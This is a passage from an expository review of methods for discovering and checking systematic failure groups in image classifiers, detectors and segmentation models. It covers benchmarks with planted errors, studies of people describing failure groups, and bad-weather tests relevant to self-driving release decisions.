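Narrowly defined groups were also harder to find. On COCO, all four methods did worse on groups like "elephants with people" than on groups like "zebras". On drawings, every method except Spotlight found fewer groups as the number of defining features rose from five to seven. Such combinations also tend to be rare, so they are the groups a team is least likely to notice by itself. All the methods had particular trouble with groups defined by position, such as pictures with the square in the upper half. The equivalent on the road might be a traffic light that hangs unusually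 low.

Often a method returned the right images but lumped several groups together. Plumb and colleagues found that between 33% and 57% of the images in missed groups, depending on the method, had ended up in a returned group that mixed two or more planted failures. A car company that sees snowy stop signs mixed with stop signs at dusk might conclude that its model fails in poor visibility generally, and needlessly keep its cars off the road in fog. The embedding usually kept the planted groups apart, and the clustering merged them. The researchers inspected PlaneSpot's map by eye in ten set-ups where it had merged many images, and in eight of them the groups were easy to tell apart. A person who sees the map may therefore spot groups that the clustering has missed.

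The results also depend on the settings. Spotlight found 88% of the groups in the trial set-ups when its minimum group size was 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half when it was 0.5% or 4%. The 1% and 2% settings also didn't find all the same groups. The researchers could choose good settings because they knew which groups they had planted, but a team testing a real model can't check its settings this way.

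### Groups built from the model's own concepts

*CB-SLICE*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes groups differently, using concepts that the model itself predicts. It works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts that people understand, such as "black bill" or "lake", and then choose the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE switches each concept on and off to see how much the final prediction changes, and keeps the concepts that most influence the model's errors. It then clusters the misclassified images by the model's predictions for these concepts. To describe a cluster, it picks the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move images out of it.

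The tests used four datasets, each with two known failure groups. In one dataset, most land birds in the training images appear against land and most water birds against water, so models tend to fail on the exceptions. The main measure was the share of a returned group's ten top-ranked images that came from the known group. On concept bottleneck models, CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.00, and Domino between 0.41 and 0.86. An older method, GEORGE, matched CB-SLICE in one of the eight comparisons.

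These scores are not discovery rates, because they don't show how much of each known group the method recovered. The paper deliberately favours small, uniform groups over complete ones. CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, so measuring the error rate on the whole group requires a separate test.

The concept predictions can help explain why a model fails on a group. In one group in the bird data, the model mistook land birds for water birds and also wrongly predicted "medium size". The size error may have contributed to the mistake, because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. Water backgrounds are a less likely cause than they first appear, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. Adding photos of land birds whose size the model misjudges might therefore help more than adding photos of land birds by lakes.

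The restriction to concept bottleneck models is a serious problem for a company that plans to release an ordinary network, because it would have to label concepts, train a second model and hope that both fail in the same way. According to *CB-SLICE*, the two kinds of model can differ a lot. In a dataset where cats mostly appear indoors and dogs outdoors, an ordinary network classified 68% of outdoor cats correctly, compared with 56% and 38% for the two concept bottleneck models. A failure group found in the second model may therefore be milder or absent in the released one. The method also can't describe a failure if the relevant concept isn't on the list of concepts.

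### Combinations too rare for any test set

All of these methods search images that a team already has, so they can't find a failure on small orange minivans seen from behind in a snowy forest if the test set contains none. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generate the missing images. In their method, PromptAttack, experts list the features that may vary within the operational design domain, such as viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. A program turns combinations of these features into short descriptions, an image generator produces several images of each, and the method ranks the combinations by how badly the classifier does on them.

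For minivans there were 18,720 combinations. The researchers tested 1,230, chosen so that every set of three values (say, orange, snowy and seen from behind) occurred at least once. With 16 images for each combination, this reduced the total from about 300,000 images to about 20,000. The smaller test can still miss a failure that needs four or five particular values at once.

The orange minivan in the snowy forest was one of the worst combinations. An older classifier, VGG16, classified 25% of the generated images as snowplows. Another model recognised the minivan when the researchers changed one feature at a time, but classified 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows when they changed all the features together. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the plow. A test set that varied weather and colour separately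 would not have revealed the problem.

A generated image may not show what the description asks for, in which case the classifier could be right to reject it. The researchers answer that a newer classifier, ConvNeXt-B, called only 1% of the same images snowplows, so most of them must show recognisable minivans. This is good evidence that VGG16's errors were real, but it doesn't show that ConvNeXt-B is reliable on real photos. When the researchers collected 16 real photos that matched the description, ConvNeXt-B called 6 of them snowplows, and VGG16 called 8. The photos were not a random sample, but if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for ConvNeXt-B would run from about 18% to 61%, far above 1%. Generated images can reveal a failure that no test set contains, but good results on them don't show that a model will perform well on real photos.

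The choice of generator also affects what a search finds. In a test with planted failures, the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than two newer versions, apparently because it followed the descriptions more closely. Metzen and colleagues add that if a generator cannot draw some marginalised group of people, the search will miss any failure on them. Some failure groups, such as images that share a particular layout, are also hard to describe in words.

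### How planted failures may differ from natural ones

SpotCheck's models failed because every training image in the planted groups had the wrong label. Real labelling errors rarely affect a whole group. Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme methods on 50 other set-ups. When half the labels in a group were wrong, the model learned all the intended failures in 36 of the set-ups. It did so in 5 when 30% were wrong, and in none when the researchers left the group out of training. They kept mislabelling every image because nothing else worked reliably, and they say it is still unknown whether such failures resemble natural ones.

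Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. A model that has learned to give the opposite answer for one group has to distinguish that group from other images, which probably gives the group a distinct place in the model's embeddings. Planted errors are also far more concentrated. Plumb and colleagues examined a natural failure in a classifier that recognises tench, a kind of fish. Earlier work had suggested that the model relied on the hands of people holding the fish. On new photos from the web, it was right on 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 under water. The model therefore seems to do worse on underwater photos rather than on all photos without people, though the evidence is only a few photos. A drop from 100% to 88% is much harder to detect than the drop from 99% to nearly zero in SpotCheck.

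The causes of failure in Domino's benchmark are closer to natural ones, since many of its models failed because a group was rare or because an irrelevant feature was correlated with the correct answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that rare groups were generally the hardest to find.

Other differences make the methods look worse than they are. A model trained on real photos has failures that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding one. To remove this effect, Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested methods on simulated predictions, with errors scattered at random outside the planted group. The methods often did better on these, but the simulated failures were also more severe, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the unplanted failures.

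### What a search is worth in a release decision

A group that a method returns still needs to be checked. On drawings, more than nine in ten returned groups were genuine, but nobody has a comparable figure for photographs, and a genuine group may still be merged with another or cover only part of the failure. Neither benchmark tested whether people looking at the images would describe them correctly. The company with the stop-sign detector should therefore check new photos of stop signs in snow before it delays its launch in snow, unless the possible harm is serious enough to justify delaying first.

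An empty search is weak evidence of safety. The methods nearly always return something, so "empty" here means that none of the returned groups holds up on new images. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has one serious failure group, and the method would find such a group 48% of the time, PlaneSpot's rate on COCO. If the search comes up empty, the chance that the group exists falls to

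0.5 × 0.52 / (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5) ≈ 34%

At the 88% rate from the drawings, it would fall to about 11%, so a team that relies on results from simple images will be far too confident. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could create "a false sense of security" and urge developers to keep running standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

A team can better estimate how reliably a method finds failures in its own model by planting the kind it fears in a copy of that model, such as errors on pedestrians with umbrellas, and counting how often the method finds them. The result would still depend on how closely the planted failures resemble natural ones, and it would apply only to the task tested. The experiments in this section all concern the classification of whole images. A self-driving car also needs detection and segmentation, for which researchers have built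 other methods.

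## Studies of people reading failure groups: does a clear theme mean a correct diagnosis?

The experiments with planted failures compared each returned group with the failures the researchers had planted. A company doesn't have a list of its model's failures, so somebody has to look at the photos in each group and work out what they have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested how well people do this with natural failures, which nobody planted. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photos. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of errors picked at random, which gave 60 groups in total. Domino clusters images by their CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot uses the tested model's own embeddings.

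Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each read 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, a student saw 20 photos with the model's errors outlined in red and wrote one description that fitted as many of them as possible. This produced 180 descriptions, three for each group.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photos of the object by how well they matched it. They looked through the 80 best matches and kept up to 40 that fit the description, without knowing how the model had done on them. They found at least 15 such photos for each of 136 descriptions and did not score the other 44. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical photos of the object.

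### How often the students were right

The students described Domino's groups correctly in 73% of readings, PlaneSpot's in 49% and random errors in 35%. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant; PlaneSpot's could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

PlaneSpot had found more planted groups than Domino, so a method that is good at finding planted groups may not be the one that helps people most. The difference between the two methods here was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the check may have favoured Domino because CLIP both formed Domino's groups and selected the test photos.

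The 35% for random errors shows that people can sometimes spot a weakness without any discovery method. Some of those descriptions may also have passed by luck. Nobody in the study described photos chosen without regard to errors, so we don't know how often an arbitrary description would pass.

With only 15 photos, the test result for any single description is imprecise. Suppose the model detects 80% of giraffes in general but 55% of those in the described group, a true gap of 0.25. The description would pass only about 55% of the time. If the true gap were 0.15, it would pass about 25% of the time. These errors partly cancel out over 136 descriptions, but a company that wants to act on one description needs more than 15 photos.

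### A clear theme did not predict a correct description

The students saw clearer themes in the groups from both discovery methods than in random errors. On average, a description fitted about 13 of the 20 photos in a group from either method, and 9 of 20 random errors. The students also found the methods' groups easier to describe.

But the number of photos that fitted a description barely predicted whether the description was correct. The correlation between that number and the performance gap was 0.08. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two methods' groups. With fewer than 90 descriptions in this analysis, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.29, but even at 0.29 a clear theme would be a poor guide to whether a description is correct.

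The students also often disagreed about the theme. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one of these groups, all three wrote that the model struggled with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. The rule for counting agreement was generous, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

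### Why the returned photos mislead

Johnson and colleagues had expected this result, because discovery methods look for errors. In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, the method returns only the photos the model gets wrong, so a model that is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people appears to fail on all of them.

Real methods usually return some correct images too, which makes the distortion less extreme but harder to notice. Let e be the model's true error rate on the group, and suppose the method is k times as likely to return an image the model got wrong as one it got right. The error rate among the returned images is then

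apparent error rate = k × e / (k × e + 1 − e)

Half of the returned zebra photos are errors if e is 10% and k is 9, and also if e is 33% and k is 2. Someone who sees only the returned photos can't tell these cases apart, although the model is nearly as good as usual in the first and may be unsafe in the second. A clearer theme doesn't help, because it shows that the photos belong together, not how the method chose them from all the photos that fit.

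When k is 1, the formula gives e itself, so a team should test a description on images chosen without regard to whether the model got them right. These images should also have played no part in the search, since the description may fit chance features of the images used there. Johnson and colleagues met the first condition but only partly met the second, because their test photos came from the same collection as the groups and could include some of the 20 photos a student had already seen.

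### How to choose the fresh images

The description first has to be clear enough for someone else to apply. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the photo, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. A photo of people only standing near a giraffe did not count. They point out that "far away from the camera" would be harder to apply because it does not specify a distance.

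The way a team searches for matching photos also affects the result. Johnson and colleagues repeated their check in two other ways, and the share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68%.

| How they chose and compared the photos | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches to the description, compared with typical photos of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
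| Best matches to the description, compared with all photos of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Photos that match the description much better than the object's name alone, compared with all photos of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and these are usually easier for the model. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 broccoli photos that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all the broccoli photos. Comparing easy photos from the group with all photos of the object therefore understates the gap. The third method finds less typical photos. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model was right on 47% of the photos that fit the description from the standard search and 30% of those from the third method. Checking that photos fit a description therefore does not make the sample representative.

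Domino came first and random errors last in all three versions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. A company that needs to know the size of a gap should draw photos at random and have someone mark which ones fit the group. This is slow for a rare group, because if 2% of photos fit, someone has to check about 2,000 to find 40. Records such as the weather at the time of each photo would make this much quicker.

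Zhang et al. score how strongly each part of an image matches a proposed description, rather than sorting photos into those that fit and those that don't. They include parts the model handled correctly and test whether errors become more common as the score rises. If snow is the problem for the stop-sign detector, the detector should miss more signs in a blizzard than in a flurry.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which concerns language models, treats the groups that a search returns as candidates rather than confirmed findings. In one of its tests, a group defined by two properties had an error rate of 88%, and adding a third raised it to 95%. It warns that such a combination is not evidence that each property explains the errors. By the same reasoning, a team that finds failures on "stop signs in snow at dusk" should also test stop signs in snow at midday and stop signs at dusk without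 snow.

### When people steer the search

The students in Johnson and colleagues' study could not test their ideas as they went along, and several said they wanted to see more photos. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that lets users do both. The user types a description, and the tool retrieves matching images from a huge web collection. The user marks whether the model is right on a few of them, and the tool uses these marks to look for images the model is likely to get wrong in the next round. A study with 40 participants compared this adaptive search with a non-adaptive one.

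Steering the search towards failures inflates the failure rate seen during it, as in the zebra example. Gao and colleagues therefore tested each description on 50 new images. The models failed on about 28% of the images that fitted the users' descriptions, compared with 7% to 9% for Domino's automatic captions. One caption, "woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", describes a scene that anyone could recognise, but the model failed on only 10% of the matching images. That is 5 failures in 50 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

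These low rates are not directly comparable to the 73% that students achieved with Domino's groups, because they are failure rates and the 73% is the share of descriptions with a large gap. Still, the results suggest that Domino's groups may be more useful than its captions, and that a person should look at the images before a company acts on the captions. To establish a performance gap, a team would need to compare the 28% failure rate with the model's failure rate on ordinary images of the same objects, found in the same way.

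### Tools for professional engineers

Professional engineers may not check their diagnoses at all. In *VibE*, Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven computer vision engineers at a technology company. The engineers seldom tested their explanations of errors before changing the model or the data. One had looked into why a food detector did badly on burgers and found that all the low-scoring photos also contained other dishes, but could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the problem. Another spent an hour or two picking out photos by hand to examine a suspected failure.

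Their tool, VibE, clusters similar images and uses a language model to suggest what distinguishes the worst images in a cluster from the best. The engineer can then search the whole dataset for a suspected cause and compare average scores, with confidence intervals. This is close to testing the idea on fresh images, because the search selects images by how well they match the words, but it also includes the images that gave the engineer the idea. The search has trouble with numbers and with negatives such as "not wearing hat", so it would be poor at checking a description like "X-rays without a chest drain".

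Yuan and colleagues tried the tool with six engineers, two for each of three kinds of model. One engineer examined an object detector's worst cluster, 109 images that mostly showed fruit in markets, and noticed that the labels were inconsistent. Some images had a box around each banana, while others had one box around the whole pile. The engineer then searched for "fruit in market" to find more images with this problem. The search matched 77 of the 109 images, and these had clearly lower scores than the rest of the cluster. The scores of the remaining 32 did not differ significantly from those of the whole dataset, though a real difference could easily be missed with so few images.

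The theme was clear and the low scores were real, but with labels like these, they did not show that the model was bad at recognizing fruit. A company that responded by collecting more market photos with the same kind of labels would have fixed nothing. Testing the model on new images would not have revealed the problem with the labels unless someone also checked them.

In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar tool for object detectors with six experts in driver assistance and automated driving. Each expert explored it for 30 minutes, using models trained on everyday photos. One noticed snow in some of the images and searched for cars in snowy weather. The tool returned eight missed cars and five false detections. It reported that the detector had found only 27% of the cars in this group, compared with 78% across all the validation photos.

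The search behind this apparent gap of 51 percentage points covered only the detector's errors. The tool then added correct detections whose embeddings lay close to those errors, and the reported scores imply that it added only three. If the validation photos contained 30 more snowy cars that the detector had found and the tool left out, the detector would have found 33 out of 41, or 80%. The expert concluded that snow cover and poor visibility can harm the detector, and may well be right, but testing this would require all the photos of cars in snow, including those the detector handled well.

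VISLIX also generates explanations of the failures, and some were probably wrong. According to its explanation of one group, the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that these objects hid part of the dog or that the detector found only part of it. The explanations of individual errors were mostly sound, and the group explanation seems to have gone wrong when a language model summarised them. *CB-SLICE* objects more generally that an explanation written by a separate model has no direct connection to how the tested model reached its answer.

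Neither study measured how often the experts' diagnoses were right. Yuan and colleagues report what the engineers did and said, and Yan and colleagues add ratings on a five-point scale. *HiBug2* (2025) reports an even smaller user study, in which four practitioners compared a new discovery tool with its predecessor and all preferred the new one on every criterion. People may prefer a tool because it gives them clear themes, but clear themes did not predict correct descriptions in Johnson and colleagues' study.

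### Beyond students and everyday photos

A company's engineers might do better or worse than the 15 students. They know their data, have more than a few minutes for each group, and can discuss it with colleagues. The students also had to give a single description even when they saw two themes, and in a pilot without this rule, people often named two separate groups at once. But the images and groups in real products may be harder to describe. COCO contains objects that the dataset's creators thought a four-year-old would recognise, and the 44 descriptions without enough matching photos probably included many of the rarest groups.

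None of these studies ended in a release decision, so they don't show whether a team that reads failure groups chooses better limits for its system than a team that sees only average accuracy and a list of standard tests. An experiment could give both kinds of team the same model and compare the errors that still occur when the model is used within each team's limits.

Failure groups can be much harder to name in medical images. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran a discovery method on a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They compared each of the 15 groups it returned with recorded facts about the patients and images, rather than asking people to describe the groups. The worst group stood out mainly because the model called nearly every X-ray in it positive, and it was right on 61% of them.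 This gives a hospital a possible reason to double-check positive results, but it doesn't explain what in the images misled the model.

Accuracy can also mislead here because the share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% between groups. In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) stress that comparisons between groups need measures that remain valid when such shares differ.

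For seven of the 15 groups, Bissoto and colleagues listed at least part of the description as "unknown". Two of these groups had the same description, "support devices, unknown" (support devices are objects such as tubes and lines), but the model detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in the other. A radiologist who knew only that a patient had a support device could not tell which rate applied.

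## Tests of segmentation and detection in bad weather

Weather is much easier to name than whatever the X-rays with the worst results have in common. Anyone can recognise fog, and a company can write "not in fog" into its operational design domain. But a low score in fog justifies that limit only if the score reflects errors that matter on the road. The fog itself must also cause those errors, rather than something that often comes with it, such as poor light or a wet windshield.

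### Intersection over union

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, such as pedestrians, it is

IoU = pixels labelled correctly / (pixels labelled correctly + pixels missed + pixels wrongly added)

Suppose a photo shows two pedestrians, one near the car who covers 9,800 pixels and one far away who covers 200. The model labels 9,000 pixels of the near pedestrian correctly, misses the far one entirely, and labels 500 pixels of background as pedestrian. Its IoU is 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000 + 500), or 85.7%. If it had also found every pixel of the far pedestrian, its IoU would be 87.6%, so missing a whole person lowers the score by less than two points.

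Testers then average the IoU over all classes to get the mean IoU. With 19 classes, a common number for street scenes, missing the far pedestrian lowers the mean by 0.1 points. The effect is smaller when testers pool the pixels of all test images before calculating each class's IoU. A safety team therefore also needs to count how many pedestrians the model missed and record how far away they were.

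### Scores in fog, rain, snow and at night

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) is a dataset of 4,006 street photos from Switzerland, about 1,000 each for fog, night, rain and snow. Each recording has only one of these conditions, so the fog photos come from daytime drives without rain or snow. The researchers kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. They also photographed each place in clear daytime weather, and annotators used the clear photo to label things that were hard to make out in the matching fog, night, rain or snow photo.

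The table gives mean IoU for several networks. Some were trained only on Cityscapes, a standard set of street photos taken in clear weather during the day, and others on all four ACDC conditions.

| Network | Training photos | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4% | 29.0% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
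| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1% | 60.9% | 74.1% | 69.6% |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

HRNet scores 80.4% when trained and tested on Cityscapes, so a company that looked only at clear-weather results would badly overestimate how well it performs in bad weather. Clear-weather training can also change which network does better. In every condition, HRNet did worse than the older RefineNet when both were trained on Cityscapes, but better when both were trained on ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes.

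These networks date from 2021 or earlier, so a company can't use their scores to determine how large the gap would be for a model it builds today, or whether night would still be the worst condition.

The means also hide differences that would change a release decision. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of DeepLabv3+ on each condition and reported the IoU for each class:

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
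|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 53.5% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| Bicycle | 40.1% | 49.8% | 66.1% | 69.4% |
| Truck | 69.3% | 8.3% | 67.7% | 61.7% |
| Sidewalk | 77.4% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 70.9% |
| Mean of all 19 classes | 68.7% | 59.2% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

The mean score was lowest at night, but the scores for people and bicycles were lowest in fog. Trucks alone account for about 3 of the 14 points between the mean scores for rain and night. Roads and sidewalks scored lowest in snow, probably because they look alike under snow cover.

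Even the IoU for people, 53.5%, isn't enough to decide whether to bar driving in fog. The network could have missed many people, or it could have found nearly all of them but drawn their outlines badly. Only missing many people would be a strong reason for a ban.

### Is the weather the cause?

ACDC's fog photos differ from Cityscapes photos in the roads they show and the camera used, as well as in the fog. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera behind the windshield in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in clear weather, so the glass may cause some of the drop in performance in the first three conditions.

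Training experiments with ACDC give a rough idea of how much of a network's poor performance in fog is specific to fog. DeepLabv3+ scored 45.7% in fog after training on Cityscapes and 68.7% after training on ACDC's fog photos. Training on ACDC's night photos, which contain no fog, produced more than half of that improvement, with a score of 58.5%. The network may have needed to learn about Swiss roads, the new camera or dim, low-contrast pictures in general. A company that saw only the 45.7% might blame the low score entirely on fog.

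The people in the fog photos may also be farther away than those in the snow photos. Sakaridis and colleagues think the low scores for people, riders and bicycles in fog probably come from the combination of reduced contrast and distant objects covering few pixels. If so, fog may hardly affect detection of nearby pedestrians, and a lower speed limit might be enough.

Photos of the same place with and without fog allow a fairer comparison. However, as *BTSeg* (2023) notes, ACDC originally had labels only for the bad-weather photos, so nobody could score a model on both photos in a pair. A company could label the clear photos itself. The traffic would still differ, but the buildings, signs and road layout would be largely the same.

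Part of the difficulty at night lies in the photos themselves. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded which pixels the annotators could label only with the help of the clear photo or the video. They then used a score that gives credit for flagging such pixels as uncertain. With perfect flags, DeepLabv3+ rose from 59.2% to 67.1% at night but only from 73.5% to 75.0% in rain, which narrowed the gap from 14 points to 8. More training images can't restore detail that the camera never captured, so a company might need another sensor or a limit on night driving. When the flags came from the network's own confidence, the night score was almost unchanged at 59.1%, and the rain score fell to 70.6%.

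Difficult conditions can also occur together. *BTSeg* describes another test set, ACG, whose 922 photos include some taken in rain at night. A model that passes on ACDC's daytime fog and on its clear nights could still fail on a foggy night, so those two results would not justify deploying it when it is both dark and foggy.

### Searching for descriptions of hard images

The ACDC researchers chose four conditions in advance. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) instead searched a long list of possible descriptions, without using ground-truth labels. They trained a newer network, ConvNeXt, on Cityscapes and ran it on three other datasets: ACDC; IDD, which contains street scenes from in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore; and WildDash 2 (WD2), which contains difficult scenes with bad weather, motion blur and varied roads.

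Their method first splits the images into hard ones, on which the network is unsure, and easy ones, on which it is confident. It then embeds the images with a vision-language model and sorts the hard and easy ones separately into 15 clusters each. It pairs each hard cluster with the most similar easy one and picks three sentences for the hard cluster from a list of 148 sentences such as "An image taken at night". If both clusters show trams but only the hard one shows rain, the method should choose the sentence about rain over one about trams.

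Csurka and colleagues compared four methods of picking the sentences. They counted a sentence as a true failure description if the network's average score on matching images was more than 0.2 standard deviations below its average on the whole dataset. The table shows what share of the true descriptions each method recovered.

| Variant | Sentences it picks | ACDC | IDD | WD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
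| TopS | Those that best fit the hard cluster | 20% | 4% | 34% |
| SetDiff | The same, after removing those that also fit the easy cluster | 40% | 44% | 45% |
| PDiff | Those that fit the hard cluster better than the easy one by the widest margin | 50% | 28% | 45% |
| FPDiff | PDiff's choices, if they also fit the hard cluster well | 30% | 32% | 48% |

Contrasting hard clusters with easy ones clearly helped, but no variant recovered more than half of the true descriptions. Many of the returned sentences were also wrong. On ACDC, the average share of a cluster's sentences that were true failure descriptions was only 24% to 44%, depending on the variant.

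The threshold for a true failure is also low. If the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 10 points, a shortfall of just over 2 points counts as a true failure. A shortfall that small may be useful for deciding which images to collect next, but it would hardly justify taking cars off the road.

All four variants returned "taken in a foggy weather" on ACDC, where it was not a true failure description. It was a true failure description on both IDD and WD2, but no variant returned it on IDD and only one did on WD2.

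The ACDC result comes from the comparison set, D in the formula for the performance gap. Every labelled photo in ACDC shows bad weather or darkness, so the network could do badly in fog and still be close to the dataset's average. Among the sentences about weather and time of day, only those about night, evening and dusk stood out. WD2 mixes easier and harder scenes, and fog, rain, snow and night all counted as failures there. A company deciding whether to bar driving in fog has to compare fog with the conditions in which it would otherwise drive, rather than with ACDC's average.

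Using confidence in place of correct labels also puts some failures among the easy images, because a network can be confidently wrong. When Csurka and colleagues split ACDC by the network's actual IoU instead, the share of PDiff's sentences that were true failure descriptions rose from 31% to 71%. The contrasting variants also began to recover "taken at night", which they had missed because the nearest easy clusters contained night images too. But they lost other true descriptions, such as those about motion blur and rail tracks, and the share of true descriptions they recovered hardly improved.

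The answer key contains errors. Two vision-language models decided which sentences fitted which images, and a match counted only if both agreed. Checked against human labels on WD2, this procedure gave the right answer 83% of the time but found only 38% of the real matches. On ACDC, "with rickshaw on the road" counted as a true failure, although the photos come from Switzerland. The two models probably mistook something else for a rickshaw.

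These results don't show whether the errors come from darkness itself or from the blur and underexposure that often accompany it. On ACDC, "taken at night", "with motion blur" and "with underexposure" were all true failure descriptions, and many of the same images may fit all three. A more sensitive camera might fix errors caused by blur, but if darkness is the cause, the company may have to stop driving at night. It could find out by comparing sharp and blurred photos taken at the same hour.

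### What the model mistakes for a person

In *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), including researchers at Bosch, studied a different kind of failure. They looked at regions that a model wrongly labels as "person" or "bicycle", not at people or bicycles that the model misses.

The method cuts out every region that the segmentation model labels as a person and runs a second model on it to detect people. If the second model detects none, the region counts as an error. For each error, the method finds the three most similar errors and generates a caption for each. It keeps the error as systematic if the pictures and captions share a theme other than a person.

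Singh and colleagues tested this on two models, ConvNeXt and Swin, using photos from BDD100K, a large collection of North American driving scenes. Both models repeatedly labelled patches of snow and parts of cars as people. They also labelled metal objects, car parts and reflections on car bonnets as bicycles. Human evaluators agreed with 83% to 95% of the method's results for "person" and 68% to 81% for "bicycle", depending on the models used.

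The finding that a model can mistake snow for a person would only weakly support a limit such as "not in snow". The mistake may make a car brake for nothing, which can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the car misses real people in snow. A rule against driving during snowfall might also be too narrow, because snow can lie at the roadside for days after the sky clears. A rule based on snow cover would fit the problem better.

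On ACDC, the evaluators found no systematic errors of this kind, even though a quarter of its photos show snow. This is only limited reassurance, because the search covered two classes and left out small regions, and the second model was less reliable in bad weather. It was right only 60% to 69% of the time when looking for false "person" labels on ACDC. The result also does not cover missed pedestrians, which are usually the greater danger.

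### Testing features chosen in advance

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed list of features to avoid themes outside the operational design domain, which an open search may return. The list is adapted from a published description of pedestrians for automated driving. It covers age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and, where the data allow, whether something partly hides the person.

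Their method crops each pedestrian from the photos and uses CLIP to label these features. It then searches every feature and every pair of features for groups with many errors. Because CLIP makes mistakes, a person checks 60 crops for each label, and the method uses the results to correct the error rates.

The same correction would work for fog. Suppose 70% of the images labelled "fog" really show fog, and 90% of those labelled "no fog" really don't. The detector's error rate is 20% on the first set and 10% on the second. The "fog" set contains some clear images, which dilute the effect of fog. The correction is

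error rate in real fog = (a × q − b × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

where a and b are the error rates on images labelled "fog" and "no fog", and p and q are the shares of those labels that are right. In this example the result is (0.20 × 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.30) / 0.60, or 25%. The corrected rate without fog is about 8%, so the true difference is 17 points instead of 10.

The formula assumes that the detector errs equally often on foggy images that CLIP labels correctly and on those CLIP misses. That may be false, since CLIP would probably miss light fog more often than dense fog, and the detector makes fewer errors in light fog. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption did not always hold in their experiments.

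They checked the correction on photos of celebrities, which already had human labels. They tested a classifier that should have recognised a person in every photo but often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the error rate was 38% by CLIP's labels, 61% after correction and 69% by the human labels. For people in hats without beards, the three figures were 33%, 69% and 51%, so the correction overshot.

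The researchers then tested three models on street and railway scenes, leaving out pedestrians who appeared very small:

- A detector tested on BDD100K failed on 22% of pedestrians who were partly hidden and not blurry, compared with about 6% of all pedestrians.
- A segmentation model tested on Cityscapes failed on 10% of adults with dark skin, compared with 1.5% of all pedestrians.
- A model tested on railway scenes failed on 87% of young people, compared with 64% of all pedestrians.

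Some of these results need further checks, including the finding that all five of the worst groups in BDD100K were "not blurry". This would suggest that the detector had more trouble with sharp pictures of people than with blurred ones, but CLIP's "not blurry" label was right only 48% of the time, and its "blurry" label 71%. These rates make p + q − 1 equal to 0.19, so the correction multiplies any difference between the two error rates by about five, including differences due to chance.

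The cause of the skin colour result is also unclear. Only about 55% of the Cityscapes pedestrians that CLIP labelled as having dark skin actually had it, and Gannamaneni and colleagues note that many of the photos are rather grey. CLIP may have given some people this label because they stood in shadow. The segmentation model might therefore be failing on people in poor light, people with dark skin, or both. These problems need different remedies, and a company could distinguish between them by comparing people with different skin colours in the same light.

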